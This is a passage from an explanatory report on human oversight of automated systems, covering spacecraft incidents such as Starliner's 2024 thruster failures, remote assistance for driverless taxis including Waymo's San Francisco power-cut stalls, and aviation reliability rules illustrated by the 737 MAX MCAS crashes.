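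The error could also have been found with a model checker, a program that searches systematically through the possible orders of events. Two years earlier, Klaus Havelund and his colleagues had used one on part of an earlier version of the executive and found several timing errors. The error that occurred in flight was of the same kind, in a part of the code they had not checked.

Remote Agent had met about 70% of its test objectives when the team ended the run. The team then designed a six-hour replacement test and ran it a little over two days later. That test met the remaining objectives, as JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reported.

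Ground controllers could rescue Remote Agent partly because the ion engine was so weak. Its maximum thrust was about 0.09 newtons, and the probe had a mass of nearly 500 kilograms, so an extra hour of thrust would change the probe's speed by less than 0.7 metres per second. This gave the team time to notice the stall, think and act, which they would not have had during a landing.

### DART hits its target

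Six years later, NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), which is unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name. The spacecraft ran on conventional software and was meant to find an old communications satellite in low Earth orbit, approach it and manoeuvre around it without human guidance.

On 15 April 2005, DART used propellant much faster than planned and then bumped into the satellite. NASA's investigators traced the problem to navigation. DART's computer repeatedly found that its estimate of position and speed differed too much from the measurements, so it discarded the estimate and restarted from the measurements. But the GPS receiver's speed reading had a constant error, so each restart brought the error back. The collision avoidance software used the same faulty estimates, so it miscalculated the distance to the satellite and did not prevent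 the impact.

Nobody on the ground intervened during DART's approach, although the spacecraft was so close to Earth that signal delay was negligible. To be a good fallback, controllers also need measurements that reveal the error, a working command link, and commands that can stop the manoeuvre. Engineers have to provide all of these before launch. Deep Space 1's ordinary flight software included a way to stop the AI, and the team had people watching for the moment when the engine should shut down.

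Even near Earth, the fallback to ground controllers can fail, as it did on the first uncrewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in December 2019. The spacecraft's clock had the wrong mission time, so its software could not time the burn needed to reach the right orbit, and it fired its thrusters far too much. Ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Controllers tried to intervene, but radio problems hampered their commands. Starliner did not reach the space station, but it landed safely two days after launch.

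### Starliner loses its thrusters

Starliner first carried people in June 2024, with two test pilots aboard, Butch Wilmore as commander and Suni Williams as pilot. As the capsule approached the International Space Station on 6 June, five of the small thrusters that steer it stopped working.

SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the findings of the investigation that NASA published in February 2026. Starliner's conventional fault protection software registered five thrusters as failed and switched them off. Switching off a weak thruster makes sense while others can do its work, but after the fifth, the remaining thrusters could no longer control the spacecraft in all six degrees of freedom (movement along three axes and rotation around each).

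Starliner could not move forward, and its control of pitch (nose up or down) and yaw (nose left or right) was degraded, so even a skilled pilot could not have docked it in that state. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that it was "no longer capable of docking" until some of the thrusters came back.

Williams described the recovery in NASA's *A Record-Breaking Astronaut* (2025). It went roughly like this:

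1. Controllers asked the crew to take manual control, about 260 metres from the station.
2. Wilmore flew with both hands on the controls, while Williams talked to the ground.
3. Controllers told him to let go, and restarted a thruster while the capsule drifted.
4. He took the controls again and corrected its position.
5. They repeated this for several thrusters.
6. At 200 metres, controllers judged that enough thrusters were working and the crew gave control back to the automation, which docked the capsule.

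Wilmore flew by hand for about an hour, and the team recovered four of the five thrusters. Williams called the pauses "a little bit nerve wracking" because the capsule was pointing at the station and nobody was steering it. She thought forward thrust was probably the best kind to lose, since losing it made the capsule less able to hit the station.

The crew also worried about handing control back to the automation. Williams said that pilots who are flying a working spacecraft by hand do not really want to give up control, in case something goes wrong during the change. The handover was acceptable at a distance of 200 metres because Wilmore would have had time to take over again if the automation had failed.

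Only the controllers on the ground could study data from all the thrusters and restart them, and only the crew could keep the capsule in place in the meantime. The automation flew well until it had too few working thrusters, and again once enough were restored. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also praised the team for challenging the flight rules, decisions that engineers write down before a mission.

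According to The Space Review, the investigators concluded that continuing was the right choice because backing away for another attempt, or going straight home, could have damaged the thrusters further and put the crew at greater risk. But Isaacman warned that the outcome could have been very different if the team had not recovered the thrusters. NASA now classes the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

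The fault was in the hardware. SpaceQ lists the investigators' most probable causes, including propellant that partly vaporised on its way to the thrusters and Teflon parts that bulged inside valves and restricted the flow. The control software's commands to fire the thrusters also contributed. The investigators found that flying by hand did not specifically cause the shutdowns, though a human takeover can add to the strain on failing equipment.

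The same recovery would take longer farther from Earth. Each restart needed at least one exchange with the ground so that controllers could see the result and tell Wilmore to resume. Four such exchanges would add about ten seconds of delay at the Moon. At Mars, they would add 25 minutes when the planet is closest and almost three hours when it is farthest. A crew there would have to restart the thrusters themselves, and would need the data and commands that only the ground team used in 2024.

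NASA eventually decided to bring the capsule home without its crew, and it undocked and landed by itself in September 2024. Ground controllers were then the only human fallback, one of the situations clause 4.4.3 covers. During the descent, a thruster in the crew module failed. One more failure on the same axis would have killed a crew, according to the investigators, and manual control would not have helped with that either.

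### How well a spacecraft has to handle

A spacecraft that is hard to fly makes a poor fallback of even a good pilot. Clause 4.5.2 of NASA's standard therefore sets a minimum on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots have used since 1969. A pilot flies a defined task and rates the aircraft from 1 to 10, depending on how well they could do it and how hard they had to work to make up for its faults:

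| Rating | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | Satisfactory without improvement |
| 4–6 | 2 | Adequate, but the pilot has to work harder |
| 7–9 | 3 | Controllable, but not well enough for the task |
| 10 | None | The pilot will lose control |

NASA requires Level 1 handling when the crew flies by hand, provided the spacecraft has had no failure that degrades its flight control. After such a failure, or when the task itself is very difficult, NASA may accept Level 2. This is reasonable, since no designer can promise that a damaged spacecraft will fly like a sound one. But it means the crew may have worse handling in the emergency that makes them take over.

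The accounts of Starliner show why the vehicle's condition matters. In Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), published a month after the docking, Wilmore said he had been tempted to rate the capsule's handling a 1, a score he had never given as a test pilot. Boeing added that he found the handling impressive even with five thrusters offline. The investigators later described a loss of forward motion and degraded control of pitch and yaw.

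Both can be true. The crew flew the capsule by hand for about two hours on the first day, when all its thrusters worked, and Williams said it flew perfectly. On the second day, Wilmore may have found the remaining axes precise even though he could not control movement in one direction. A rating describes how well a pilot can do a particular task, and pointing the capsule is a different task from docking it. To judge whether a crew could rescue a damaged Starliner, a mission planner would need ratings from pilots doing the whole job in the damaged vehicle.

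### Landing on the Moon

Ground controllers can help least during a lunar landing. NASA's deep-space rules extend the manual control requirement to vehicles such as lunar landers. Bayt exempts phases in which there is nothing to steer, such as a descent under parachutes, but this exemption would not cover a lunar lander, which descends on its engines.

Suppose a lander is 100 metres above the surface and descending at 3 metres per second when the crew sees that the automation has chosen a spot full of boulders. They have about 33 seconds before touchdown. To move 60 metres sideways, they tilt the lander by about 17 degrees, which accelerates it sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared, then tilt it the other way to stop. This takes:

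time = 2 × √(60 / 0.5) ≈ 22 seconds

That leaves the crew 11 seconds to recognise the danger, pick a new spot and take over. They can gain time by slowing the descent, but this uses propellant. People on Earth would see the boulders 1.3 seconds late, and any advice would take another 1.3 seconds to reach the crew, plus the time to speak it. Mission control can give useful advice earlier in the descent, but it can't fly the spacecraft at the end.

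Astronauts must be fit to fly if they are to pilot a spacecraft. Williams described 30 to 45 days of rehabilitation and medical tests after her nine months in space, partly to restore her balance and agility. Astronauts travelling to the Moon are weightless for only a few days, but a crew landing on Mars after a journey of six months or more would have no time to recover first. An automatic landing might then be safer, even if the astronauts could have flown the lander well when they left Earth.

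### Small crews without mission control

Landing on Mars takes minutes, but the rest of the mission takes years, and something will break that nobody planned for. NASA's researchers consider this a serious risk. *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture* (Gore, Vera and colleagues, 2021), the agency's official statement of the risk, says that as crews get less real-time support from the ground, they may be unable to respond adequately to unanticipated critical malfunctions or to detect procedural errors that threaten their safety.

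The risk statement gives no probability, but its reasoning is strong. Faults that no written procedure covers need people who understand the system deeply, and a crew of four cannot include a specialist in every system. Today those specialists work in mission control and at the companies that built the hardware. Losing that team also creates the second danger, undetected mistakes, because a controller who follows a procedure along with the crew can notice a skipped step while there is still time to go back.

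NASA and Boeing had months to diagnose Starliner's thruster problems, with ground tests and the spacecraft itself docked to the station, and still could not settle whether it was safe to fly home in. Williams said that even she and Wilmore could only partly follow the discussion, because radio dropouts interrupted the meetings and they had other work. They could stay on the station until a different kind of capsule arrived, whereas a Mars crew with the same fault would have no other vehicle to wait for.

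Training can narrow the gap. Before the flight, Williams and Wilmore kept up their general space station skills alongside their Starliner training, with a robotics class every month or six weeks and a practice spacewalk in a large pool every quarter. Williams said astronauts used to rehearse particular tasks but now focus on skills, because the real job always differs from the plan. Lisanne Bainbridge recommended a similar approach for operators who face unknown faults. Their training enabled Williams and Wilmore to join the station's crew for months when they had expected to stay about a week. But both had lived there before, and people on the ground could help them throughout.

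### Tools for diagnosing faults on board

Software could give the crew some of the ground controllers' expertise. In 2012, Jeremy Frank and his colleagues at NASA tested this with crews in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat and flight controllers in a separate room. The scenarios included system failures and medical emergencies, with communication delays for the Moon, an asteroid near Earth (50 seconds) and Mars (300 seconds). For each delay, the team compared existing space station methods with a set of new tools, including text messaging and better displays for alarms and procedures.

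Longer delays generally meant more work for both the crew and the controllers, and the new tools reduced that workload. When the delay increased from 50 to 300 seconds, the crew's workload rose with the old methods but stayed level or fell with the new tools. One likely reason is that a crew with good information on board has less need to wait for the ground, and text messages let both sides keep working while they wait.

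The results were preliminary, and a crew that feels less busy can still choose the wrong repair. The tools mostly helped people share information and follow procedures, which is easier than working out the cause of an unfamiliar fault.

Software that can diagnose the causes of faults has existed for decades. Remote Agent's diagnosis program could infer from a spacecraft's movement that one of two thruster valves was stuck, and recommend a way of steering that used neither. But its engineers had modelled only the subsystems and faults that the experiment needed. For a fault outside the model, which is the kind NASA worries about, the program might find no explanation or return a wrong one that fits the readings.

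A diagnostic tool is automation too, so the crew has to be able to notice and correct its errors. Student operators in one life-support simulation followed a wrong automatic diagnosis about half the time. Suppose a tool for a Mars crew misdiagnoses one fault in 20, and the crew catches half of those errors. They would then act on a wrong diagnosis for one fault in 40. If they would misdiagnose one fault in five without the tool, they are much better off with it, but they would be out of practice at diagnosis when the tool was wrong.

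Like any independent information source, the tool needs its own computer and power supply. The crew should also be able to see the raw measurements behind its diagnosis, so they can check whether a pump it has marked as failed is still drawing current.

Specialists on Earth can still give a second opinion when there is time. If a fault on the way to Mars won't take effect for six hours, the crew can send them the data and the tool's diagnosis, and they could spend several hours on it even with a 45-minute round-trip signal delay. Meanwhile, the crew can begin with steps that are easy to undo, such as switching to a backup pump, and leave the irreversible ones until the answer arrives. If the fault will take effect in ten minutes, the crew will have to decide for themselves whether the tool is right.

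## Remote operators of driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis use learned models to interpret their surroundings. They have no driver on board, so when a car needs human help, it contacts a remote operator over a mobile network. The signal takes a fraction of a second, compared with minutes for a crew near Mars, but the operator may be busy with another car.

### Advice and control

In remote assistance, a human operator answers queries from the car or suggests a path, and the car does all the steering and braking. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the operator steers and brakes over the data link. If the link fails, a remotely driven car loses its driver, while an assisted car can carry on or pull over by itself.

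In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from the driverless lorry company Aurora, states that its remote staff can only give information or advice. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, replied that it had never used remote driving. It had built a tool that let an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

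Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph.

### One request from start to finish

At Waymo, a request goes roughly like this:

1. The car's software finds a situation ambiguous and sends a question.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent with the right certification.
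3. The agent studies the scene and sends an answer or a suggested path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a question from any other car.

The agent has to understand a street they were not watching a moment earlier. Zoox, another robotaxi company, gives its staff a tool that shows what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and the car's planned actions. This helps them catch up, but it does not give them information independent of the car.

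The median one-way delay between Waymo's cars and its remote agents is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. The whole exchange takes seconds, so most of that time is spent on the agent's response. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent answers.

Signal delay matters much more in remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph and more than 8 metres at 100 km/h.

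Nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance. An assisted car can make up for some delay by checking the advice against the current scene. In one example from Waymo's reply, a car waited to follow a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

A driverless vehicle's behaviour while it waits for a remote operator depends on the company and the situation. If nobody responds to a request from one of Aurora's lorries, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. A Waymo car that has sent a request to cross a junction with dark traffic lights stays where it is until an agent replies. This is harmless for a few seconds, but not if agents fall behind on requests and the car has to wait longer.

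### How many operators a fleet needs

The average number of busy operators depends on three things:

busy operators = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

For a fleet of 1,000 cars, an ordinary day and a city-wide emergency might look like this:

| | Ordinary day | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Each car asks | Every 2 hours | Every 10 minutes |
| Each answer takes | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
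| Busy operators | About 8 | 200 |

A company needs a few more operators than its average workload requires, because requests arrive unevenly. The standard call-centre formula assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length. By that formula, if the fleet had nine operators on an ordinary day, about three-quarters of requests would wait, and the average delay over all requests would be more than a minute. With 12 operators, fewer than one in five would wait, and the average delay would be about three seconds.

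Twelve people can look after 1,000 cars as long as the cars need help at different times. A power cut or a flood is like a common-cause failure because it gives all the cars the same problem at once.

Suppose the company had 70 operators during the emergency, and each car drove for ten minutes between receiving an answer and sending its next request. The operators could answer 35 requests a minute. Cars in the queue would not make new requests, so the queue would eventually stop growing, but by then each car would wait about 17 minutes for an operator. At any moment, about 580 of the 1,000 cars would be waiting.

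### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

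Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to remote agents rose far above their usual level, and the agents took longer to answer. Some cars sat at junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back.

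Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, so reports of more than 1,500 stalled cars were wrong. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases. The count includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, so outsiders cannot apply the formula to that evening. A rough estimate suggests that the peak in requests overwhelmed the agents more than the total did. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. If every crossing had taken one minute of an agent's time, the work would have taken about 117 hours, enough to keep 11 agents busy from noon to 11 p.m. In February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about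 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A similar number in December could have handled the requests if they had arrived steadily, even with other cities to serve, but not if a large part of them had arrived within an hour.

One delay can also cause others, because a car waiting at a junction blocks the traffic behind it, which may include other driverless cars. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately could fail to account for this.

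The backlog affected emergency services too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders. According to San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

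Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's design was also part of the problem, because the cars were designed to wait, and they blocked junctions when there were too few remote operators.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer questions. This should help more than a modest increase in staff. If the cars in the emergency example sent one-tenth as many questions, the company would need about 20 busy operators instead of 200.

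### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote operator can answer promptly but incorrectly. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

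The car acted correctly until the remote agent answered no. Why the agent gave that answer is still unknown. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and its account does not include what the agent could see or how long they looked.

Waymo's cars can reject human advice when they have good evidence against it, such as a detected cyclist in the suggested path. This protection is weakest when a car requests help because its own evidence is unclear. That was the case with the bus, so the car had little basis for overruling the human.

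The wrong "no" was also much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", which would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. The "no" sent the car past children who might have been crossing the road. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any "no" about a school bus, although both agents would see the same pictures.

Remote staff can also make the scene safer after a crash. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student walking to school, then stopped in its lane. An agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

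### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla's crash filings with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, include a crash that happened while a remote operator was driving. According to Tesla's description, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395*, the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston in May 2026. It went onto a grassy slope while getting remote help to leave the road, then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator continued the recovery. The car had no passenger, and Tesla reported no injuries.

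Tesla listed the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in a crash report. The news site Electrek (2026) found that this was the first such entry in Tesla's 22 reports of separate crashes involving its automated driving system.

Remote operators had crashed Teslas at least twice before, both times in Austin with an employee on board as a safety monitor. In July 2025 a car would not move forward under automation, and the monitor asked for support. The operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator took over a stopped car and drove it into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

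The January filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, lists the automated driving system as "verified engaged", although according to its description the human took control before the crash. Anyone who counted crashes from that field alone would blame the automation for an error that happened under human control.

All three crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit, which makes a crash less severe but does not help the operator see a stump in the grass. It is hard to judge how risky each remote driving session is from three of 22 reports without knowing how many sessions there were. The operators also take over when the automation is already stuck, so they get harder situations than an ordinary driver would.

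### Cars that do not ask for help

Remote assistance usually begins with a request from the car. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously, so if a car makes an error that it does not detect, there may be no human watching.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026). The ban took effect on 11 November and will stay in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents, and it also paused freeway driving in its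 other cities.

The DMV and Waymo do not mention remote staff in the statements Walford quotes, so the statements do not show whether any of the cars requested help or received bad advice from an agent.

An earlier incident suggests that one reason a car might not ask for help is that it has not recognised a road closure and so has no uncertainty to report. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes. In a recall filing the next month, Waymo explained that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software and returned to the freeways in late July, but the DMV concluded from the November incidents that the problem persisted.

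To fix this, Waymo would need a check that does not depend on the car detecting its own uncertainty, rather than more agents. The check could be a live feed of road closures from the highway authority or an alert when several cars leave the marked lanes in the same place.

### Rules for remote staff

California regulates some of this work. Zoox says that its training for remote staff meets section 227.38(f) of the DMV's rules. Under a 2024 state law, AB 1777, companies had until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency services can reach a human within 30 seconds. The dispatcher in San Francisco waited more than 50 minutes. The 30-second limit does not apply to how quickly an agent must respond to a car.

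The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in spring 2026 that it had found no federal standards for remote assistance. The office announced a bill that would cover where remote staff work, their qualifications, signal delay and reporting. NHTSA has set conditions in one case, an exemption for Zoox that expressly allows remote guidance and requires training and reporting. In July 2026, the agency gave companies until the end of the month to stop their cars from interfering with first responders, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

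Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government license operators who are responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge.

Much of the American debate is about where remote agents are located. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, which Markey's office considers a safety risk. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Transportation Secretary to investigate the practice (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Agents need to know American road rules, but the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. The extra delay of a tenth of a second to the Philippines is also small when an answer takes several seconds. In San Francisco, the number of requests was a bigger problem than the agents' location. Rules on surge staffing and on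 what a car does when nobody answers would address these failures more directly than rules on location.

### What the companies do not disclose

The companies argue that remote staff are not critical to safety because the car remains responsible at all times. Zoox says its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance in 2025, and says the audit confirmed that the assistance follows industry best practice. Waymo also reports that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

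That crash record is the companies' best evidence because it reflects any help that agents gave. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. However, a Hunter College analysis, which Walford summarises, found that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. Waymo's comparison with drivers in the same areas is fairer in principle, since roads differ between cities, but Waymo did that calculation itself. Both figures leave out incidents such as a blocked ambulance.

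Critics reply that outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on people. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in. Waymo told him that the number of requests was not material, since the cars resolve most of them alone, and that detailed figures were trade secrets. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

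The total number of requests would be a poor measure of safety by itself. It would be more useful to know how many answers changed what the car did, and how many of those were wrong. If agents gave 10,000 such answers a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean ten mistakes a day, while one in 100,000 would mean one mistake every ten days. Both rates are consistent with what the companies have published.

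With 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, each car can use an average of 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour, which may be plenty on a normal day. In an emergency, the number on duty matters less than how many more agents can start work within minutes. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it could add agents to match demand, but could not say how many it had added to handle surges.

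## How reliable the automation must be

An error in an automated system causes an accident only if neither a person nor a backup corrects it in time. Automation can therefore make more errors if the people and machines behind it catch more of them:

accident rate = rate of dangerous errors × unrecovered fraction

A dangerous error is one that would cause an accident if nobody acted. The unrecovered fraction is the share of these errors that neither the human nor a backup corrects in time. If the human is the only fallback, it is:

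unrecovered fraction = 1 − P(notices) × P(recovers after noticing)

Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and the operator notices 99% of these errors and recovers from 95% of the ones they notice. The operator then fails to recover from 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95% of the errors, which leads to about one accident every 1.7 million hours (6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour).

The operator makes this system about 17 times safer than it would be alone. Most of the remaining accidents come from failed recoveries, so a perfect alarm would only reduce the fraction of failures that go unrecovered from 5.95% to 5%.

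### Errors that also mislead the operator

This calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to recover from. But some errors also corrupt the information that the operator needs. On Air France 447, ice in the pitot tubes both disconnected the autopilot and gave the pilots wrong airspeeds. If a share *c* of errors does this, and the operator never recovers from those, then:

unrecovered fraction = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 5.95%

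| Case | Unrecovered fraction | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| No errors mislead the operator | 5.95% | 0.60 |
| 10% of errors do | 15.4% | 1.54 |
| 10% do, but the operator recovers from all the others | 10% | 1.00 |
| 1% do | 6.9% | 0.69 |

If 10% of errors mislead the operator, the accident rate can't fall below 10⁻⁶ per hour, however good the operator is. Giving the operator more independent information, so that only 1% of errors mislead them, prevents more accidents than perfect training would.

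Common causes limit backup computers in the same way. Suppose a computer fails once in 1,000 missions, and 5% of its failures have a cause that would also disable any identical copy:

| Identical computers | Chance that all of them fail in a mission |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A second identical computer makes total failure about 20 times less likely, but a third barely reduces the risk further. If the second computer had a different design and shared only 0.5% of the first one's failures, the chance of losing both would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶, less than an eighth of the chance of losing all three identical ones.

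### One in a billion hours

Aviation has the best-known numerical targets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on design rule 25.1309 for large aircraft, sets a lower limit on how often a failure may occur when its effects are worse:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
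| Hazardous | The crew may be too busy to do their tasks properly; a few people may die | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure goes back to British rules for Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. They wanted Concorde's systems to do better than that, so they set a limit of one in 10 million hours. Checking the total for every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally:

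10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The target therefore applies to each failure condition, and the allowance for all of an aircraft's systems together is about 100 times larger. The number 100 was assumed for convenience. The FAA has kept the target because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat the target as a goal for the accident rate.

If the errors in the first example were one failure condition on an aircraft, they would cause accidents about 600 times too often, or about 1,500 times too often if 10% of them also misled the pilots. To meet the aircraft limit with the original operator, the automation could make only one dangerous error in about 60 million hours. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about one death per three million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. The same automation and operator could therefore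 be close to the normal risk on a road but far too dangerous for an airliner.

Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely the failure is. It counts several failures as one if engineers can't show that the failures are independent. For example, a single sensor fault might both trigger a dangerous movement and hide it from the pilots, leading to a crash. That design would be unacceptable even if the sensor failed only once in 10 billion hours.

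If designers can't practically eliminate a silent failure that could contribute to a disaster, they can limit how long it stays hidden, so that the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is at most 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours. To keep the rate of both systems failing within 10⁻⁹ per hour, the main system could then fail no more than about once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

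### How the aircraft rules credit the crew

Designers may count on pilots to correct a failure, but the FAA expects designers to verify first that the warning will appear in all the situations where pilots need it, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. The response can't require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks.

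If the design passes, the safety analysis can treat the pilots' response as successful. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. In effect, the analysis treats either none or all of the failures as unrecovered.

Counting on the pilots to respond can change a failure's class. If a failure would be catastrophic without their response but only major with it, counting on them raises the allowed rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, a factor of 10,000. If the failure happens at that higher rate and 1% of crews don't recover, it causes a disaster once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

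The FAA has good reason to distrust exact figures for human error, because a manufacturer that could enter a pilot failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could justify almost any design. But the all-or-nothing method is safe only if engineers are very cautious about what they expect pilots to do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was not cautious enough with the 737 MAX. To make it handle more like earlier 737s, the company added conventional software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

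Boeing classed this failure in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would begin to respond within about four seconds and, if necessary, switch off the electric motor that moved the tail. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a wrong angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS. The same reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement without these other alerts.

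MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but at high speed they could not move the tail enough by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) uses MCAS as an example of automation that follows its fixed program and overrides a human's correction.

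The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. If there were no unreported cases, one crew in three recovered. With so few cases, the true share of crews who fail to recover could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Even 9% would be far too high for a failure that Boeing had classed as major. If the failure occurred at the highest rate allowed for that class, it would cause a crash about once in a million flight hours.

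In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more such accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Boeing's later redesign compares both sensors and turns MCAS off if they disagree. Two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, so the software doesn't need to identify which reading is wrong. MCAS now activates only once for each high angle of attack event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

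### New rules on pilot response

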